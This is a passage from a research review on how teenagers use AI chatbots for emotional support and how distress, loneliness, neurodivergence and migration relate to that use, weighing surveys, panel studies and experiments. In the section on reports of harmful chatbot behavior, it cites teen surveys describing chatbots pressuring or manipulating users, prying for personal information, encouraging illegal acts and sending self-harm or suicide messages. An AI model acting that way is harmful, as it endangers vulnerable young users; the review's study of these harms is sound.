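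The wording of the question probably accounts for much of the gap. RAND's researchers first asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and then whether they had asked one for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A 16-year-old who feels nervous and asks ChatGPT how to apologize to a friend should answer yes to RAND's question. On the OxWell list, she might just as truthfully mark "friends" and the school counselor but not chatbots, because she doesn't think of ChatGPT as mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that presenting chatbots alongside clinics and counselors may have made their estimate conservative.

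Age matters too. In RAND's survey, 24.1% of young adults had asked for such advice, compared with 23 of 229 respondents aged 12 to 14. More than half of the OxWell students were in the school years for ages 11 to 14.

The date of the survey also matters. An earlier RAND survey ran in February and March 2025, according to Okechukwu and colleagues, just as OxWell was starting, although RAND's later paper dates it to 2024. HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI* (2025) reports that 13.1% of its 1,058 respondents had sought mental health advice from AI, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. That age group makes up about 40% of the population surveyed, so the figure for under-18s must have been only about 7%. Most of the difference between 2.7% and 19.2% therefore disappears when we compare teenagers surveyed at about the same time, and question wording could explain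 the rest.

The increase from 13.1% to 19.2% in RAND's own surveys is probably too large to be chance, but it should be interpreted cautiously because the wording changed slightly between them. The growth seems to have come from occasional users. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, but they made up between 8% and 9% of all respondents in both surveys.

The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* is harder to reconcile with OxWell. It found that 25% of nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The two surveys cover nearly the same place and period, and the Fund's slightly older sample could not by itself produce a ninefold gap. The true share of English teenagers who seek comfort from chatbots is therefore probably well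 above 2.7%. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, notes that published estimates range from 3% to 70% of AI users, a spread that a recent review attributed to inconsistent definitions.

The comparison between groups may still be accurate even if the total is too low. If every group of students overlooked half of its chatbot use, the odds ratios would hardly change. But they would be wrong if some groups were more likely than others to describe a chat as mental health support. Distressed students may well be more likely to describe it that way, because they more often think of their problems as mental health problems.

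Helpfulness ratings also depend on wording. In RAND's second survey, 91.7% of users found the advice helpful, but two-thirds of all users chose "somewhat helpful", an option that OxWell did not offer. Many of them might have chosen "neither helpful nor unhelpful" on OxWell's form.

### How closely distress and use go together

RAND's survey included no questions about diagnoses, so it provides little information about which respondents were anxious or depressed. The closest measure was whether they had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. Those who had were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice (adjusted odds ratio 1.89), which fits OxWell's finding that many users already receive care. But whether teenagers talk to a physician depends on their access to one as well as their distress.

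A much larger Canadian survey measured symptoms directly. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 at four Ontario school boards answered anonymous questionnaires between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had used a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. Among these students, 57.7% had emotional problems above the threshold the researchers treated as clinically serious, compared with 29.2% of the others.

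Those percentages give the share of users who were distressed. The share of distressed students who used chatbots can be calculated from the published numbers. About 35% of students with serious emotional problems had used a chatbot for emotional reasons, compared with about 14% of the rest. Use was two and a half times as common among distressed students, but nearly two-thirds of them had not used a chatbot in this way. The threshold for serious emotional problems was fairly loose, with about a third of all students exceeding it, so exceeding it does not amount to a diagnosis of anxiety or depression.

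Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that, before any adjustment, serious problems were 98% more common among emotional users than in the other group. After the researchers allowed for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork and "mattering" (the sense of being important to other people), the difference fell to 26%. Emotional users were also lonelier and felt they mattered less, which accounted for much of the original gap. If chatbot use makes teenagers lonelier, though, allowing for loneliness removes part of the harm the researchers wanted to measure, and 26% could be too low an estimate of the chatbot's effect. It could equally be too high if distress drives teenagers to chatbots.

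In the Ontario study, the link between emotional use and distress was weaker among gender-diverse students than among boys, and did not differ significantly between school levels. Chatbots might do gender-diverse students less harm or more good, but the weaker link could also result from the scale used to compare the groups. For example, the share of students in distress can double from 20% but not from 60%.

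The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 students between October 2025 and April 2026, with findings similar to the Canadian survey's but less detailed. Nearly a third used AI for advice about relationships or problems, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. Students who used it for these purposes or for emotional support were lonelier, had worse mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behavior. High school students used AI more overall, but middle school students were more likely to use it when sad, stressed or lonely. The students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled in the charity's mental health programs, so they may not be typical of American teenagers.

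### Distressed teenagers who stay away

An average link between distress and use can hide very different reactions to the technology. Surgo Health, a US health data company, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025 and sorted them by their attitudes to AI and how they used it. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) describes six types:

- "Thriving Light-Touch Pragmatists" (32%) have good support and use AI in moderation.
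- "Low-Use Anxious Skeptics" (10%) are distressed and keep their distance from AI.
- "High-Hope, High-Use Skill-Builders" (10%) use it heavily for learning and creative work.
- "Curious Low-Concern Learners" (10%) are confident and use it to explore and solve problems.
- "Emotionally Entangled Superusers" (9%) are emotionally vulnerable and turn to AI for connection and coping.
- "Worried Strivers" (7%) are under pressure and see AI as a threat to their future.

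Almost all of the remaining 22% had never used AI. About as many distressed young people avoid AI as rely on it most heavily. Anxious teenagers use chatbots more on average, but some evidently distrust them. LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely to be among the anxious skeptics, while Hispanic AI users were more likely to be among the superusers.

These labels combine a person's state of mind with how they use AI, so it is partly true by definition that "entangled" users are vulnerable. Links with circumstances outside the definition are more informative. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in the entangled group.

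A second Surgo study focused on people who used AI for mental health support. It found that 12% of those reporting mental health struggles did so, although The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* gives 12% as the share of all the young people surveyed. Their reasons fit the compensatory explanation well. About 65% said they turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Use was two to three times as likely among those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, and among those who had not known that professional help was possible. MindSite News adds that the chatbot did not suggest professional help in 41% of cases, which could harm someone who does not know that such help exists.

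### Neurodivergent and "vulnerable" children

There is much less evidence on autistic teenagers and those with ADHD. Students in OxWell reported whether they identified as neurodivergent, a category that covered autism, ADHD and similar conditions, and the analysis included this as one of ten characteristics. Okechukwu and colleagues do not name it among those significantly linked to using a chatbot, finding it helpful or wanting more support. Neurodivergent students apparently did not differ significantly from others on these measures after adjustment for symptoms, loneliness, bullying and the other factors.

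They may still have used chatbots more than other teenagers did. Autistic teenagers are more often anxious, and they may also be lonelier or more often bullied. Any of these could lead them to use chatbots, so an analysis that adjusts for them removes part of the difference it is trying to measure. A school deciding how many of its autistic students need advice about chatbots would want the unadjusted comparison, while a researcher asking whether autism itself attracts teenagers to chatbots would want the adjusted one. Both figures would still combine autism with ADHD, although the theories predict different problems for each.

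Commentators often cite a British report as evidence about neurodivergent children, but its definition is broader. Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) comes from a UK online safety charity that surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025. It counts a child as vulnerable if at least one of these is true:

- The child has an Education, Health and Care Plan, an official document that sets out the support a child with special needs should receive.
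- The child receives special educational needs support.
- The child has a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help.

Under this definition, a girl with dyslexia and a boy who sees a specialist for diabetes could both count as vulnerable. The definition would exclude an autistic girl with no diagnosis or extra support and a boy whose depression nobody has noticed. Recent migration is not one of the criteria.

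Internet Matters found that 71% of vulnerable children use AI chatbots, against 62% of other children. The differences are larger in why they use chatbots and how they regard them. Half of the vulnerable users said that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all users, and 23% said they use chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to, compared with 12% of all users. Half of the vulnerable users had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, compared with 40% of all users. Because "all users" includes the vulnerable children, the gaps between vulnerable users and other users must be somewhat wider than these figures show.

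These differences are striking, but they rest on perhaps 150 vulnerable chatbot users. Since 64% of all the children used chatbots, the figures imply that only about a fifth of the sample was vulnerable. Splitting the vulnerable users into autistic children, children with ADHD and children with anxiety would leave too few in each group for a reliable comparison.

Among older students, the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports more use of AI for this purpose by those with a declared disability. The survey covered 2,020 of the university's students. A quarter had used AI for mental health support in the previous six months, as had more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. Disability is again a mixed category, and university students have already managed a transition that many neurodivergent teenagers find difficult.

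### A direct test of effect modification

Nearly all of these surveys compare how much different groups use chatbots. A preprint from China, *Not All AI Use Is Equal*, is one of the few to test whether the link between use and symptoms is stronger for some teenagers than for others. The researchers surveyed 2,500 high school students, aged 15 on average, in a less-developed region where many parents have left to find work. They asked about four kinds of AI use, including social and emotional use, and about whether students preferred AI to people. They also measured depression, anxiety, self-injurious thoughts and behavior, and emotion regulation (the ability to manage one's feelings).

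Social and emotional use of AI was associated with all three kinds of symptoms, as was a preference for AI over people, but using AI to get information or complete tasks was not. Nagata and colleagues report a similar pattern among young adults, for whom using AI for learning was even associated with less depression and anxiety. Both results support Kardefelt-Winther's argument that researchers should ask about people's reasons for use.

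Social and emotional use had a pronounced link to symptoms among students with weak emotion regulation and a much smaller one among those with strong regulation. In the earlier equation separating heavier use from effect modification, the last term, which combines use with a trait, was therefore not zero. Suppose two girls confide in a chatbot every evening, but only one can usually calm herself. Her depression score would be only slightly higher than that of a similar girl who never confides in a chatbot. The gap would be much wider for the other girl.

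Chatbots would produce this pattern if they harmed only teenagers who cannot manage their feelings, but it could also appear if they had no effect. Teenagers with poor emotion regulation may open a chatbot when they feel worst, while those with good regulation may discuss their feelings with it out of curiosity. Emotional use would then be a sign of depression mainly in the first group. The questionnaires may add to the difference, because students who regulate their emotions well tend to have few symptoms, which leaves less room for their scores to vary.

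The result also cannot be applied directly to any of the groups considered here. People with ADHD often struggle to calm strong feelings, so the finding gives reason to expect a stronger link among them, but the study did not compare students by ADHD diagnosis. The study measured depression and anxiety as outcomes, so it cannot show whether chatbots affect already depressed teenagers more strongly. Although labor migration shaped the students' lives, it was mostly their parents who had moved.

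### Reports of harmful chatbot behavior

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, two US criminologists, asked teenagers directly about harm from chatbots, because symptoms are only an indirect sign of it. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* describes their national survey of 3,466 people aged 13 to 17, about 60% of whom had used a conversational chatbot. Nearly a third (32.3%) said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured. In addition, 18.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to do something unethical or illegal, 14.7% reported messages promoting self-harm, and 13.0% reported messages about suicide.

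In all, 47.1% reported at least one of 13 such experiences. Hinduja describes this as nearly half of young users, but the university's account also describes it as nearly half of the teenagers surveyed. The difference is large, since 47% of everyone surveyed would be 78% of users.

Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, heterosexual teenagers more often than others, and White teenagers generally more often than those of other races. Thirteen-year-olds reported more harms than older teenagers. Hinduja and Patchin call the result for sexual orientation counterintuitive, because earlier research had found that LGBTQ+ young people face more risks online, and they want further study.

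Boys may report alarming messages more often because they have more of the conversations that produce them. They were more likely to have used a chatbot, and more likely to report every motive for using one, including friendship and emotional support. The researchers compared the groups with chi-squared tests, which show whether two percentages differ by more than chance would produce but do not adjust for how much or how each group uses chatbots. A boy who spends hours in violent role-play will see alarming messages more often than a girl who asks for advice once a month, even if the chatbot treats them the same way.

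Differences in how teenagers answer could also contribute. Some, perhaps more often boys and younger teenagers, tick shocking answers for fun. A girl who receives the same intrusive question as a boy might regard it as normal for an app and not report it. This survey in particular warrants some caution because its finding that boys are more likely to seek emotional support from chatbots conflicts with RAND's finding that girls and young women had about twice the odds of asking for mental health advice. In Ontario, too, girls used AI for emotional reasons more than boys did.

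The comparisons by sex, sexuality, race and age don't show whether anxious, autistic or recently migrated teenagers see more harmful messages. But they give reason not to assume that a group at more risk elsewhere online is also at more risk from chatbots.

### Cause, reporting and missing teenagers

None of these one-time surveys can show whether distress or chatbot use came first. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the Jed Foundation, acknowledged this limit to NPR. The link between chatbot use and suicidal history in the foundation's data is especially easy to misread. A 17-year-old who attempted suicide at 13 and began confiding in a chatbot at 16 would add to the association, although the chatbot could not have caused the attempt.

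Statistical adjustment does not establish whether chatbot use causes depression, even in a sample as large as Ontario's, because it can account only for what the questionnaire measured. For example, a parent's illness might make a girl depressed and also reluctant to confide in her family, so she turns to a chatbot instead. If the survey did not ask about the illness, her depression could be wrongly attributed to the chatbot. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

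Teenagers also differ in what they are willing to disclose. In RAND's second survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Its younger respondents joined through an adult in their household who belonged to the survey panel, so some may have worried about a parent seeing their answers. OxWell's students answered at school without giving their names, which should have made honesty easier, though sitting near classmates could have made it harder. If secrecy is more common in one group, perhaps because its families disapprove of seeking help, a survey will understate that group's chatbot use.

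A quarter of the 32,102 students who agreed to take part in OxWell stopped before the section on mental health support, so they never reached the question about chatbots. Students with ADHD may be more likely to abandon a long questionnaire, and those who read English slowly may run out of time. The researchers also left out two schools outside the mainstream system, and a survey taken during the school day misses absent students, including those too anxious to attend.

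Recently arrived teenagers are the hardest to find in these data. RAND conducted its survey only in English, and 718 of the 1,727 young people it invited did not respond. Surgo offered its survey in English and Spanish. OxWell recorded ethnicity, but its ten characteristics did not include country of birth or time since arrival, so its data could not show whether a girl in Liverpool had moved there from Syria eight months earlier or had grandparents who were born there.

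## Studies that follow young people over time

Researchers can question the same people repeatedly to learn whether distress or chatbot use comes first, but few have done so with teenagers. The main study is a 2022 panel of Chinese adolescents, and much of the other evidence comes from adults.

### How a cross-lagged study works

Suppose researchers ask the same students about depression and chatbot use in March and again in September. They can then make two comparisons. Among students who used chatbots equally in March, did the more depressed ones use them more by September? And among students who were equally depressed in March, did the heavier users become more depressed? Two equations express this:

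September use = a × March use + b × March depression

September depression = c × March depression + d × March use

The terms b and d are called cross-lagged effects because each links one measure to the other at a later date. If b is positive and d is close to zero, depression seems to lead to use rather than the reverse. Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations. Suppose b is 0.10 and two students had the same use score in March, but one had a depression score one standard deviation higher. That student's use score in September would be 0.10 standard deviations higher than the other's.

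Stable differences between people can distort both terms. For example, a girl may have been fairly depressed for years and always used chatbots a lot. She fills in the March questionnaire during an unusually good week, and by September she is as depressed as usual. In the data, she looks like a heavy user who became more depressed, although the chatbot didn't affect her mood. Enough students like her would make d positive.

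Researchers can compare each person with her own average, asking whether she is more depressed than usual after a period of using chatbots more than usual. The standard method, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, needs at least three rounds of questionnaires. It removes the influence of anything constant about a person, such as a long-standing tendency to worry, but not of events that change both mood and chatbot use, such as a parent's illness.

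Research on social media shows that following the same children over time can reveal a link that comparing different children would miss. *Social media use and depressive symptoms during early adolescence* followed 11,876 American children. Those who generally used social media more were no more depressed than the others, once the researchers had allowed for family and demographic factors (−0.01). But when a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later (0.07 and 0.09 in the two intervals with clear effects). Higher symptoms did not predict later use. The researchers had plenty of change to analyze, since average use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day over the three years, according to UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025).

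### A panel of Chinese adolescents

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. The students completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and rated five statements about dependence on AI adapted from smartphone addiction scales. One statement was about trying and failing to spend less time on AI, and another about feeling anxious and upset without it.

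The table gives the main results in standard deviations, adjusted for each outcome's earlier level and for gender, age and family status. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Spring symptoms → autumn AI dependence | 0.104* | 0.078* |
| Spring AI dependence → autumn symptoms | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Spring symptoms → autumn use of AI to escape problems | 0.072* | 0.074* |
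| Spring symptoms → autumn use of AI for company | 0.050* | 0.057* |
| Spring symptoms → autumn use of AI for entertainment | −0.041* | −0.021 |
| Spring symptoms → autumn use of AI for information | −0.053* | −0.038* |

Students with more symptoms of depression or anxiety became more dependent on AI over time, but dependence did not significantly predict later symptoms. The effects of symptoms were medium-sized by the conventions for this type of study, but small in practice. A student whose depression score was one standard deviation higher in spring would score only about 0.07 points higher in autumn on a dependence scale from 1 to 4.

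The findings on motives fit the compensatory explanation well. Distressed students became more likely to use AI for escape and company, and both motives predicted later dependence (with coefficients of 0.11 to 0.12), while using AI for entertainment or information did not. However, the indirect effect through each motive was tiny. For depression and escape, it was 0.072 × 0.115, or about 0.008. The measures also overlap, because a student who says she uses AI to avoid being alone has already partly described dependence. With only two rounds of data, the researchers could not test whether distress first changed students' motives and those motives then led to dependence. They had to combine two links measured over the same months.

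Huang and colleagues conclude that "excessive panic" about AI dependence is unnecessary for now, but their data are too weak to offer much reassurance about today's chatbots. The published figures imply that the effect of dependence on later depression could plausibly range from about −0.01 to 0.045, which includes a small harmful effect. The study also surveyed students only twice, which is too few times for the standard method of separating changes within a student from stable differences between students. Nearly a quarter of the original 5,057 students missed the second survey, though they differed only slightly from those who stayed.

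The technology has also changed. The study's definition of AI covered social robots, chatbots and voice assistants such as Apple's Siri. The published definition includes ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot as examples, but neither was available in spring 2022, when the students first answered. Those answers must therefore have been mostly about voice assistants and much simpler chatbots, which could not sustain a long conversation about a quarrel with a friend.

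The threshold for dependence was also low. The researchers counted students as dependent if their average score was above 2 on the four-point scale, so a student who disagreed with four of the statements and agreed with the fifth would have been included. By this measure, 17% of students were dependent in spring and 24% in autumn. These percentages are a poor guide to how many teenagers have a serious problem, but the threshold does not affect the coefficients, which use the full range of scores.

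The six-month gap between questionnaires may also have hidden short-lived effects. Huang and colleagues suggest that any harm from dependence might last only a few days, and they cite research in which people lost interest in a chatbot as its novelty wore off. The theory that reassurance feeds anxiety predicts that the urge to ask again returns within hours. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, recommends measuring young people's chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to capture short-term changes, for example with brief questionnaires during daily life.

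### A year-long study of adults

A more recent study found effects in both directions. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Every four months, they asked how often people had used chatbots socially, such as for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each round, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

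People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). He advised against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots.

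The researchers found evidence of harm on only one of their two measures of loneliness, a single question about emotional isolation. On the other, a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later on, but heavier use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that a few months of chatbot use might change how isolated someone feels without changing their more stable, long-standing sense of connection to others. This is plausible, but Folk and Dunn urge caution, and the link with isolation could also be a chance result, because the analysis was exploratory and the two measures gave different results.

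The researchers tested whether major events, such as moving home, starting a relationship or going through a breakup, might explain the link instead. A breakup tended to leave people feeling less connected four months later, but none of the events led to more chatbot use. This makes them a less likely explanation, though a slow falling-out with friends would not have been on the list.

The study is also limited as evidence about teenagers because its participants were 40 years old on average, and their friendships were probably more settled than those of a 14-year-old who has just changed schools. Fewer than half the participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys. If the people who became loneliest were the most likely to drop out, the study could understate the harm.

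### Social anxiety among college students

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese students three times over a short period. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction in both intervals between surveys, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

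A shy student might feel less alone on the evenings she spends with a chatbot, but also find the cafeteria harder to face because she has spent less time there. If so, the finding would support the theory that chatbots can help anxious people avoid what they fear. But it could equally arise because students who have always been socially anxious are also the ones who find chatbots supportive. The researchers tried to separate these explanations with the random-intercept model, but it did not converge. The results therefore show only which students became more anxious, not whether chatbots were the cause.

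### Middle school students in the United States

Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told NPR in October 2026 that preliminary data suggest the link between AI use and poor mental health runs both ways. Children with worse mental health seek out AI for help, she said, and using it may then make their problems worse. Her group has studied middle school students in one US state, including those who use chatbots for companionship, but the study was still awaiting publication at the end of October. Until other researchers can examine its sample, timing and effect sizes, it adds little evidence that companions make distressed teenagers worse.

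The group's published study of chatbots, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux and colleagues, 2026), analyzed what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps on devices that their parents monitored. The researchers counted each day a child used a particular app, and found that 62% of these days involved using AI as a tool and 6% involved talking to it like a friend. The study did not measure mental health, so it cannot show whether any of this use was harmful.

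It does, however, show a problem for studies that rely on questionnaires. The typical young person in the sample used AI apps on only four days, while the heaviest user used them on 247. An average effect across the group would mostly reflect children who barely use chatbots, and could be close to zero even if the heaviest users were badly affected. Maheux and colleagues also note that most people misreport their own digital habits. They recommend combining records of use with psychological measures, which would avoid relying on a teenager's memory of the past four months.

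### Companion users on Reddit

Researchers can also study change over time using what people have already written. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Replika users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in its main Reddit forum. They collected all of each person's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after that person first posted or commented in a Replika forum.

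The researchers compared them with two other groups. The first was 13,016 people who posted in forums about Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant, which helped separate the effects of a companion from those of an interest in AI. The second was 17,191 people who posted in forums about films or cute animals. People in the second group had no starting date, so the researchers assigned each person an artificial one, chosen from the dates on which they had been active.

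The comparison used propensity score matching, then difference-in-differences. In matching, researchers use earlier characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to join the companion group, and compare people with similar chances. In difference-in-differences, they compare how much each group changed. As an invented example, suppose Replika users mentioned loneliness in 2% of their posts before the starting date and 4% afterward, while similar film fans went from 2% to 3%. The Replika users' share rose by two percentage points and the film fans' by one, so the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

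After users began posting about Replika, they expressed more emotion and grief, wrote more readably and focused more on other people, but they also used more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts. It is unclear whether the increase in grief was good or bad, because expressing grief may be a healthy way to cope with a loss. The researchers also interviewed 15 companion users, who described emotional validation and practice for social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal.

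Matching makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it cannot account for events just before a person started using Replika. For example, a man whose wife has died might download Replika and also begin writing about grief and loneliness. If his earlier posts were about films, the researchers could match him with someone who had suffered no loss. The starting date is also imprecise, because people may use Replika for months before they post about it. Some of the change could also come from the forum, where other members' stories may encourage people to write more openly about suicidal thoughts they already had.

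Reddit users post under pseudonyms, and their ages and diagnoses are largely unknown. The sample may include some depressed or autistic teenagers, but the researchers could not identify them or compare them with other users. The study is a reason to take harm from purpose-built companions seriously, but it cannot show who is most at risk.

### Direction of cause in anxiety and depression

The evidence that distress comes first is fairly consistent. Depression and anxiety predicted later AI dependence among the Chinese adolescents, and isolation predicted later social use among the adults. Nagata and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their review, but the Chinese panel is the only study they cite that followed adolescents' depression and anxiety over time. The finding also fits the reasons teenagers give for using chatbots, so it probably holds for current products.

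Studies have not settled whether companions worsen anxiety or depression in teenagers. The only published study to follow adolescents over time found no significant effect, but it measured dependence on older technology. The later studies that suggest harm looked at loneliness in adults, social anxiety in college students and what people write on Reddit. A small harmful effect on average seems plausible, and the studies do not rule out a larger one among the heaviest users.

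In the Chinese panel, depression led to greater dependence, so depressed students had more exposure to any harm. The researchers did not report testing for effect modification, that is, whether dependence predicted a greater rise in symptoms among students who were already depressed. The Association for Psychological Science notes that it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

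### Autistic teenagers, ADHD and migration

None of the published studies described here followed autistic teenagers, teenagers with ADHD or recently migrated teenagers as separate groups. For ADHD, Nagata and colleagues cite only interviews and one-time surveys. In one of those surveys, adolescents who had more trouble with self-control, planning and managing emotions were more likely to use generative AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. This suggests why they might use it more, but a one-time survey can't show how they fare a year later. Follow-up studies of these groups may exist elsewhere, particularly in specialist research on autism or migration.

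Studies could compare how each teenager feels after months of heavier chatbot use with how she usually feels. A teenager's autism does not change between surveys, so it cannot by itself explain why she feels worse than usual. Researchers could estimate the link between heavier use and feeling worse separately for autistic and non-autistic teenagers, then compare the two. For recently migrated teenagers, the most informative period would be the first year or two after arrival, when researchers could check whether chatbot use falls as friendships form.

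## Controlled experiments with people

An experiment can separate a chatbot's effects from the reasons people use it, which studies that follow people over time cannot fully do. Researchers randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else, so the groups should be similar on average in mood, friendships and all other respects. If one group then ends up lonelier, the chatbot is the likely cause.

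Researchers cannot randomly assign anxiety or autism, though. Suppose they randomly give half of a large group of teenagers a companion and have the others keep a journal. The companion users end up lonelier than the journal writers, by 3 points among anxious teenagers and by 1 point among the rest. The companion caused both increases, and the 2-point difference between them is called effect modification. But anxiety might not explain that difference, because the anxious teenagers may also have already had fewer friends. The experiments described here rarely compare effects between such groups, and most of their participants were adults.

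### A friendly chatbot and a plain one

One experiment with young teenagers tested how a chatbot's style affects what they think of it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children online. Each child, aged 11 to 15, read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. GPT-4.5 wrote both scripts, which were almost equal in length.

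In the "relational" script, the chatbot writes like a best friend. It tells the student that it cares, that it is proud of them and that it will always be there to listen. In the "transparent" script, it says that AI has no feelings, refers to what many students experience and keeps a neutral tone. In both scripts, the chatbot encourages the student to speak to the group, and the student decides to try the next day.

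The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

In the researchers' adjusted analysis, every difference except the one in helpfulness was statistically significant, so they concluded that children found the two styles similarly helpful. That conclusion is doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness (0.41) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31) and, judging by the published averages and spreads, would have been significant in a simple comparison of each child's two ratings. Children probably thought the friendlier chatbot was somewhat more helpful, so a company that made its chatbot plainer could not assume that children would value its advice as much.

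Every child read both scripts, so the differences in ratings must come from the scripts themselves. But the scripts differ in more than warmth. The plain chatbot offers another explanation, that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, while the friendly one accepts the student's account and says it hates that this happened. The plain chatbot's gentle doubt might be more useful to a depressed teenager who assumes that people dislike her.

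Most children preferred the friendly chatbot anyway. Excluding 31 children who wanted neither or were unsure, about 67% chose it, 14% chose the plain one and 19% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious on their children's behalf, with 53% choosing the friendly chatbot and 29% the plain one. The wording of the question may explain part of that gap, because the parents' answer options described the chatbots as a friendly "best-friend" and an honest "helper", while the children's options were labelled Chatbot A and Chatbot B.

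### Which children preferred the friendly chatbot

Children who chose the friendly chatbot were more anxious than those who chose the plain one. Their adjusted anxiety scores were 51.3 and 44.9, on a scale where the average American child scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Children who chose the friendly chatbot also had higher stress scores (55.8 against 51.6). Their parents reported worse family relationships (46.6 against 51.9), and worse peer relationships than parents of children who liked both chatbots equally.

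Two of the expected links were weak or absent. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly by preference, although parents rather than children reported them and may have missed some. The results for social isolation were borderline, with no clear difference between any two groups.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style especially appeals to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. The anxiety scores seem to support a weaker conclusion, because the children who chose the friendly chatbot were about as anxious as the average child, while those who chose the plain one were unusually calm. The comparison also depends heavily on a small group, since the published percentages imply that only about 35 children chose the plain chatbot.

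The researchers randomized only the order of the scripts, so the link with anxiety has the same weaknesses as a one-time survey. For example, 58% of the children had already tried a companion app, which could have shaped their tastes. The link with anxiety held when the researchers adjusted separately for companion use and for diagnoses, but the link with stress generally weakened.

The study provides little evidence about diagnosed children. Parents reported that 47 of the children had at some point been diagnosed with anxiety, 26 with depression and 15 with autism, and the study gives no separate figure for ADHD. If the autistic children chose as the others did, only about two preferred the plain chatbot, far too few for a comparison. The study also required both parent and child to be fluent in English, which would exclude many recently arrived families.

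Reading a script is also very different from using a companion. The children spent about 15 minutes on a survey about someone else's bad day. A chatbot's promise to always be there might become tiresome after many conversations, or it might matter most to a child who is lonely late at night. The researchers showed that a few friendly phrases make a chatbot seem more human and emotionally closer, which could be a step toward emotional reliance. They acknowledge that they did not measure reliance, and nobody in the study had the chance to develop it.

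### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 of the university's first-semester students. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities: texting another first-year student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on day 15.

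Only the students who texted a person became significantly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, 404 Media reports, compared with about 2% for both those who chatted with Sam and those who kept a journal. However, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. A chatbot can therefore comfort someone in the moment without making them less lonely two weeks later. This could help explain why so many teenagers in surveys call chatbots helpful even though lonelier teenagers use them more.

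Sam failed even though a GPT model, used to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, scored it higher than the human partners for empathy and engagement. The trial's lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, describes these ratings in an interview, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* (Hepburn). Students expressed less empathy toward Sam than toward each other, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they have supported someone else.

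A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group or a party. About a third of the students who texted a peer exchanged contact details. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, because the human partners both needed support and belonged to a social network, while Sam did neither.

The human partners also had an advantage, because they had met the students briefly in person before they began texting, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. She adds that most of the students were not very lonely at the start. That left less room for improvement, but it can't fully explain Sam's result, because students with a human partner did improve.

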